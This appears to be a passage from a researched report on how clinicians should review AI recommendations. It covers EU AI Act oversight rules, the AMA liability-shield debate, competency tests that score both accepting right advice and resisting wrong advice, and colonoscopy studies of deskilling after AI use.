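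The EU's AI Act addresses human review more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organization that uses such a system must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Most hospitals will probably fall into this group, according to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*.

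None of this applies to AI in medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the new start date as August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. High-risk systems that the Act lists separately, including those for emergency patient triage, have until December 2, 2027. A model on sale before its deadline is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly, so some hospitals may use such systems for years.

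The date may not be the only thing that changes. The European Commission has proposed making medical device law the primary framework for these products, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The European Parliament's health committee has since approved its own version of the wider device reform, which largely keeps the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

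Professional regulators already set duties for clinicians personally. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, states in *Good medical practice* (2024) that records should usually include the relevant findings, the information shared with the patient, the decisions made (including decisions to take no action), and whether and when to review them. These duties are the same whether or not the doctor used AI. A UK doctor who records the five items listed earlier would cover most of this information.

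### The dispute over a liability shield

In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product harms a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA wants to hold manufacturers and vendors responsible, along with hospitals or insurers that require doctors to use a particular product. The AMA also wants laws that require AI companies to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

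The AMA's best argument concerns errors a doctor cannot catch. For example, an AI system might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may be unable to see which results it used. If the hospital also requires the doctor to use that system, holding the doctor alone responsible seems unfair. Contracts can make this worse. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a heart-screening tool, in which the developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors.

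That case is also a reason to be cautious about a shield. If the law protects the doctor and a contract protects the developer, an injured patient may have nobody to claim against. The AMA's plan avoids this only if lawmakers enact its duties for developers along with its protection for doctors. A broad shield would also weaken one of the doctor's reasons to check the AI's recommendations. The doctor is often the only person who knows a relevant fact, such as that the patient bled from an ulcer in March, but "used as intended" could come to mean little more than reading the recommendation and clicking on it. There have been so few lawsuits to date that it is hard to show doctors need protection this broad.

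The shield would also do little for the radiologists in Bernstein's experiments. The AI was right in the cases where jurors judged them most harshly, so the product did not cause the harm. A law that protects doctors who follow wrong advice, but not those who reject right advice, would give doctors another reason to follow the software. A narrower law could cover mandatory tools whose inputs the doctor can't inspect. Requiring vendors to publish error rates would do more to help doctors who have good reason to disagree with the software, and the AMA's call for performance data could achieve this.

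## Teaching the skill and keeping it

The EU's AI Act will eventually require competent oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it does not set a test of that competence. Hospitals therefore have to define good review, teach it, and check that staff can still do it a year later.

### What a clinician should be able to do

*Shaping the Future of Digital Health Education in Canada* (Rees, Nowell and Risling, 2025) takes competency to mean "an observable ability of a health professional". An examiner can watch someone do a task, but can't observe whether that person "understands the limits of AI". The table gives tasks for five parts of the work, using earlier examples.

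| Ability | Task | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how often an alert is right | Sensitivity is 33%, specificity is 83%, and 7% of patients have sepsis. What share of alerts are right? | About 13% |
| Spot an unsupported citation | A plan cites the US prescribing information for half-dose apixaban in a 68-year-old | Finds the passage and shows that she meets only one of the three criteria |
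| List missing actions | A plan for a urinary infection contains an antibiotic, a CT scan, tramadol and water | Lists the missing steps, including stopping the leftover amoxicillin |
| Name the patient fact that changes the plan | A sepsis alert recommends antibiotics and two liters of fluid | Names advanced heart failure, and explains why it rules out the fluid but not the antibiotics |
| State what would change one's mind | Software suggests a scan for a lung clot, and the GP blames anemia | Names a finding that would justify the scan, such as a low oxygen level |

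The GP should answer the question about the scan before learning anything more about the patient, because a doctor who has already written down "low oxygen" will find it harder to explain away a low reading.

### What the published frameworks leave vague

Rees and two colleagues list digital skills for Canadian health professionals and suggest how to assess each one. Two of the skills are close to the abilities in the table. Students would show "critical thinking and evaluation" by analyzing case studies of how well a digital tool works, and "clinical decision support and evidence-based practice" by using digital tools to make decisions in simulations. A student could do well in both without seeing a wrong recommendation. The list is a proposal by Rees and colleagues, not a national standard.

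Health Education England, the health service's training body, commissioned the University of Manchester to write the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Digital Healthcare Technologies Capability framework*. The NHS published it in 2023 to help staff find gaps in their knowledge. The accompanying foundation-level courses cover how health services use AI, what to tell patients, legal and ethical duties, privacy and biased data. These topics are sensible, but an examiner would also need a standard for how well a nurse should perform.

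The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) is writing national AI competencies for students, trainees and practicing physicians. Its *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* gives fall 2026 as the target for the final report. Many schools started teaching AI before the competencies were finished. The share of US and Canadian medical schools with AI in the curriculum rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% in 2024, according to the same page.

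*What the AI era doctor should know* (2026) reviews the competencies proposed for medical students and calls the recommendations fragmented. Patient Safety Learning's *Clinical Competency in the Age of AI* summarizes a white paper that examined 23 frameworks and counted critical appraisal of AI recommendations among the most important skills for patient safety. None of the descriptions above specifies how often a clinician should catch wrong advice, or whether one who rejects right advice should lose marks.

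### A trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan

Before Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team tested physicians with planted errors, it ran the trial reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Sixty licensed physicians from several institutions in Pakistan took part between December 2024 and May 2025. All of them first took a course on using LLMs. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4o as well. As in the later trial, each physician had 75 minutes for up to six written cases, and experts graded their reasoning.

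Of the 58 physicians who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took roughly ten minutes a case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

The trial appeared in *Nature Health*, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. LUMS reports that the course lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognize AI errors. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), had specified at least 10 hours on using ChatGPT, writing prompts and evaluating the output. LUMS also reports that physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved red flags (warning signs of serious disease) and facts about the patient's situation that the AI seemed to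 have missed.

The trial is strong evidence that access to GPT-4o helped these physicians with these cases, but not that the course helped, because both groups took it. The published summary nevertheless concludes that the result underscores a "critical need for AI education". Goh's American trial does little to support that conclusion. GPT-4 raised the scores of physicians without such a course by only about 2 points there, but those physicians scored 74% with conventional resources, so the AI had much less room to help them. The cases and models differed too.

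To measure what a course adds, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take it or not, and then test both groups with the same AI system.

### How training can raise scores and leave physicians open to wrong advice

A course can make physicians more accurate on average while making them worse at resisting an AI system's errors. In an invented example, a physician is right at first in 60 of 100 cases, and the system is right in 90. Only the system is right in 35 cases, and only the physician is right in 5.

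| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (RAIR) | 14 of 35 (40%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Final accuracy | 73% | 85% |

After the physician learns to trust a good system, 12 more patients in 100 get the right answer, but the physician is half as likely as before to resist the system when it is wrong. Those errors are few, but they may be the dangerous ones if Qazi is right that the AI tends to miss red flags.

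Nobody measured RAIR or RSR in the Pakistani trial, so it can't show whether this happened. The team's later trial with planted errors shows only that such a course isn't enough to prevent it.

### A test that scores both mistakes

A fair test needs right and wrong recommendations in an unpredictable order, and an answer from the clinician on either side of each one:

1. The clinician reads the case, then records an answer and how sure they are.
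2. The clinician sees the recommendation and can open its sources.
3. The clinician records a final answer and the fact or source that decided it.

Suppose the test has 40 cases and the advice is wrong in 16 of them. A typical trainee is right at first in about 60% of cases. In the 24 cases with right advice, the trainee will be wrong at first in about 10, and these give the score for adopting right advice. In the 16 cases with wrong advice, the trainee will be right at first in about 10, and these give the score for resisting wrong advice. Here is how three trainees with the same first answers might do:

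| Trainee | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the software | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 24 of 40 |
| Always follows it | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 24 of 40 |
| Judges each case | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 40 |

If the examiner had used only the cases with wrong advice, the trainee who ignores the software would have scored 100% and the one who judges each case would have scored 80%. Trainees would soon work out that the best strategy for such a test is to always ignore the software. On a ward with a good system, the same habit would make them miss many right answers for their patients.

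The examiner has to include wrong advice far more often than a good system would give it. With an error rate of 5%, it would take more than 300 cases to get 10 in which the trainee starts with the right answer and the advice is wrong. The higher error rate may make trainees more alert during the test than they are at work, so their scores probably overstate how many errors they would catch on the job.

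The wrong recommendations should be real errors from the hospital's own system, including several plans with a missing step. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests giving students an AI-written list of diagnoses, some of which sound plausible but don't fit how the body works. It also recommends oral exams in which students reason aloud, which makes it harder for them to pass off AI-generated reasoning as their own.

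A single sitting is a poor measure of one person's skill. A trainee who resists wrong advice in 7 of 10 cases scores 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. For a class of 20 with the same average, the interval would be about 63% to 76% if the decisions were independent. The test is therefore much better for judging a course than for deciding whether one doctor passes. An examiner who needs an individual result should combine several sittings and read the reasons the doctor gave.

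### Whether routine AI use weakens unaided skill

A clinician who passes such a test may still lose the skill later, which is called deskilling. The best-known evidence for deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One of the doctor's main tasks is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by drawing a box around a suspicious spot on the screen.

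Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centers then used the software on some days and not others, on a random schedule, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

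| | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, doctors found adenomas in 6 fewer patients per 100 than before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 fewer). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it.

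A trial that compared only the table's two rows from after AI's arrival would show a gain of about 3 points from the software, even though there was no gain over the period before AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that some randomized trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group were already used to it.

The fall has several other possible explanations. All four centers introduced AI, so the study had no comparison center to show what would have happened without it. Poland suspended its bowel screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from before AI arrived and 1,382 from after. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The two centers with the highest detection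 rates at the start also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

It is also unclear how much the fall mattered to patients. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), but these were too rare to settle the question.

### Replies and later studies

In a published reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of this kind may be harmless. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practice that part less and can pay more attention to others. A doctor with AI might spend less effort scanning for polyps and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation, and say it becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities staff need when the AI is absent or wrong.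 The Polish study doesn't show that doctors used their attention better elsewhere, so this is only a possibility.

In another reply, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov are more worried. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes traveled less across the screen when AI was on, and suggest that doctors wait for the software's boxes instead of searching. Budzyń's team answered that its study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs trials to test whether the effect is real.

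A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
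|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterward than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, those in Poland were still using AI on other days, whereas those in Norway had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI.

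That explanation is plausible, but a study by Okumura and colleagues counts against it. The doctors in the study also alternated between colonoscopies with and without AI, and over three years their unaided detection did not fall. In its February 2026 *Reply to Henry and East*, the team reports no evidence of deskilling but urges caution. Doctors tend to improve with three years of practice, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

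The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and they too had gained experience by then. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm.

Together, these studies make a large, lasting loss of skill seem less likely than the Polish result alone suggested, but a temporary loss is still quite possible. Because they concern spotting polyps on a screen, they give little basis for guessing whether a doctor who stops working out diagnoses because an LLM does it would lose more skill or less.

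### Never learning the skill

A trainee who relies on AI from the start never develops the skill, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* calls "never-skilling". In its example, a student asks an LLM to list the possible causes of sudden breathlessness, and so never learns to tell heart causes from lung causes.

Researchers can check whether AI has affected experienced doctors' skills by comparing their unaided performance before and after they started using it. Trainees have no earlier performance to compare, so researchers have to compare the unaided performance of people who trained with AI and people who trained without it.

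Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it, over at least 500 supervised procedures each. The researchers examined each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%).

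This is the opposite of never-skilling, but it is weak evidence. The figures are less precise than the 6,000 patients suggest, because the comparison is between two groups of only three doctors. The doctors were not randomly assigned, and one naturally careful doctor in the AI group could account for much of the gap.

AI can also help teach clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to grade breast ultrasounds. Those who learned with AI scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* pooled 12 trials and found that AI-assisted training worked better than traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures, but not for clinical assessment and diagnosis.

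How trainees use AI probably matters. If the AI only draws a box around a spot on a screen, the trainee still practices deciding what the spot is. An LLM that lists the diagnoses can leave the student with nothing to practice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites studies that link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking among early trainees, but weaker students may use AI more. Until someone compares trainees who learned diagnosis with and without LLMs, it is safer for students to work out their own list before they see the LLM's.

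### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most common proposal for keeping the skill is regular practice without AI. Both replies to the Polish study recommend periods with the AI switched off, and van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. *Augmentation or erosion?* also proposes checking how competent clinicians are without AI, but labels this the author's own suggestion. None of them cites a trial showing that such practice preserves skill.

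Switching the AI off for some procedures may not be enough to preserve doctors' skill. In the Polish study, doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, but their unaided detection fell anyway. If AI caused the decline, ordinary work without AI did not prevent it. Practice may need to include feedback on what the doctor missed, which a routine colonoscopy doesn't provide.

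A loss of skill is also hard to detect in one doctor's ordinary work. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies by the same doctor before AI and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged 34 each in the later period. Recorded cases with known answers are more practical, since every doctor can review the same ones. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* likewise proposes measuring skill on matched cases without AI. It warns that clinicians get more AI support on harder cases, so a simple correlation between heavy support and poor later performance wouldn't prove that the support caused it.

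The trials described here tested delayed display of AI output only for its immediate effect on decisions, and none followed clinicians for months to see whether the delay preserved their skill. Everett and colleagues found no clear difference in total scores between physicians who saw the AI's answer first and those who saw it second. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes DEFT-AI, a method for supervising trainees that requires them to state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's. This should give them more practice at reasoning for themselves, if they try. The kidney specialists who knew a GPT-5 suggestion was coming gave unusually poor first answers, so a supervisor should grade the first answer as well as the final one.

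Case review with feedback has the best rationale, because a reviewer can show clinicians the right answers and missed cases that they rarely see in their own work. But none of these studies tested whether case review improves how clinicians judge AI recommendations.

A department could test at little cost whether monthly practice sessions work. Suppose it has 30 clinicians and a stock of old cases with agreed answers. It randomly picks 15 clinicians to start the sessions in January and has the other 15 start in July. In each session, clinicians answer six cases alone, see the AI's advice, answer again and then discuss the right answers. In June, all 30 take the 40-case test and answer some new cases without AI. If the first group is better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, the sessions are probably working. The department can also compare the two groups' answers on the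 cases without AI to see whether the sessions improved the clinicians' own diagnostic skill.
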